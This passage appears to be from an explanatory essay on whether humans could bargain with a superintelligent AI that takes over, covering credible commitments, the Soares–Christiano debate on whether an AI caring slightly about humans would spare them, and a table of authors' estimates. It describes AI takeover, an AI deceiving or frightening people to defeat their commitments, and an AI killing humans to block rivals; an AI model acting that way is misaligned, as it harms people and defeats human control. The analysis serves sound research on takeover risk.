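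The other is that believable promises are hard to make. Suppose the AI offers humans 10 a year, but its chance of winning will rise to 99% next year. Fighting would then leave humans with an average of −4, so the AI could withhold the 10 without giving them a reason to fight. People who foresee this may prefer to fight while they still have a chance. DiGiovanni lists tools for interpreting AI systems among the ways AIs might make their commitments verifiable. The same tools could help people trust an AI's promise, provided the AI couldn't fool them.

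The room for a settlement shrinks as the AI becomes stronger. If it has a 99.9% chance of winning and would lose 0.1% of the total value at stake by fighting, it won't give up more than 0.2%. A superintelligence might concede even less, although a tiny share of the reachable universe could still be far more than people own now.

### An AI that cares slightly about humans

An AI might also leave people something because it cares about them a little. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that doesn't care about them at all. It could burn plants and animals for energy or block the sunlight that people need. It might also kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence.

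In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that killing humans would increase the AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Keeping Earth livable might delay its expansion by about a month, and guarding against human resistance would set it back even less. Another commenter thought the AI could spare several superintelligent guards for every person. With so little at stake for the AI, even a very weak preference for human survival could be enough for it to let people live. A trillionth of humanity's yearly resources is about $100, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature and many other causes.

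Using Soares's figure, the amount Christiano has the AI give up is still at least a trillion times as much as one star system. An AI that considered only whether giving this up affected human decisions could therefore refuse while much less certain that it had no effect. Christiano's argument relies more on the AI's own preferences and on rewards it might receive from others. For example, humans who kept control elsewhere could simulate AIs that believed they had won, and reward those that treated people well. Soares thinks an AI could recognize the real world, partly because it would have far more computing power there than any simulation could provide.

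Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the premise that a little concern would be enough. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the AI would have to care in exactly the right way. People who want to preserve nature might still remove its cruelest parasites, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly edit them to suit its tastes. It might also grant every wish that fit within a small budget, including someone's wish to destroy humanity.

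The disagreement is partly about what counts as survival. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he counts replacing humans with improved copies as death. Christiano also expects many deaths for reasons other than indifference. AIs at war with each other might urgently need resources, and a weaker AI might kill people because it couldn't otherwise control them.

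An AI that cared about humans might give them more than the least they would accept. If it wanted them to have 10, it would give them 10 even if they would have accepted 5.

### When a commitment could raise the share

A human commitment to refuse low offers can raise the humans' share only while the AI would lose more by using its best alternative to a deal than by giving humans what they would get without one. The commitment must also bind every group that could make the deal instead, since those groups could compete as the responders in Zurich did. If people really would refuse, the AI's ability to predict them helps them, because they don't have to prove that they would. But their refusal must survive anything the AI does to persuade, deceive or frighten them.

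People also need some assurance that the AI will pay. They could demand payment in advance, but an AI that grows stronger could take it back. Refusing is therefore more useful if it can get people something that will stay safe, such as property that other AIs have a reason to protect.

Few of these authors give probabilities, and they consider different kinds of AI:

| Author | What would help humans keep a share | How likely the author considers it |
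| --- | --- | --- |
| Soares | People release an AI only if it would keep its promise | Very unlikely |
| Salib and Goldstein | Humans and AIs still have something to trade | Possible for longer than many people expect |
| Assadi, on AXRP | AIs fear that seizing human property would endanger their own | Plausible if AI progress continues |
| Thompson | The AI is patient and values future human output | Patience is likely |
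| Goldstein | Both sides judge each other's strength correctly and keep their promises | Failures of both kinds are especially likely |
| Christiano, replying to Soares | The AI cares at least slightly about humans | At least about 50% |

Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%, rather than 99%. Another commenter first gave a 50% chance that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered it to about 20%. These estimates include cases where people survive because the AI cares about them or because of its dealings with others, so they don't measure how often human commitments would succeed.

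Commitments are most likely to help early, while AIs still need people. In the first example, a demand for 15 a year works while replacement costs 30 and fails once the cost falls below 15. People who want to keep the higher payment have to secure it before then, but the less they understand the AI, the harder it is to know how much time they have.
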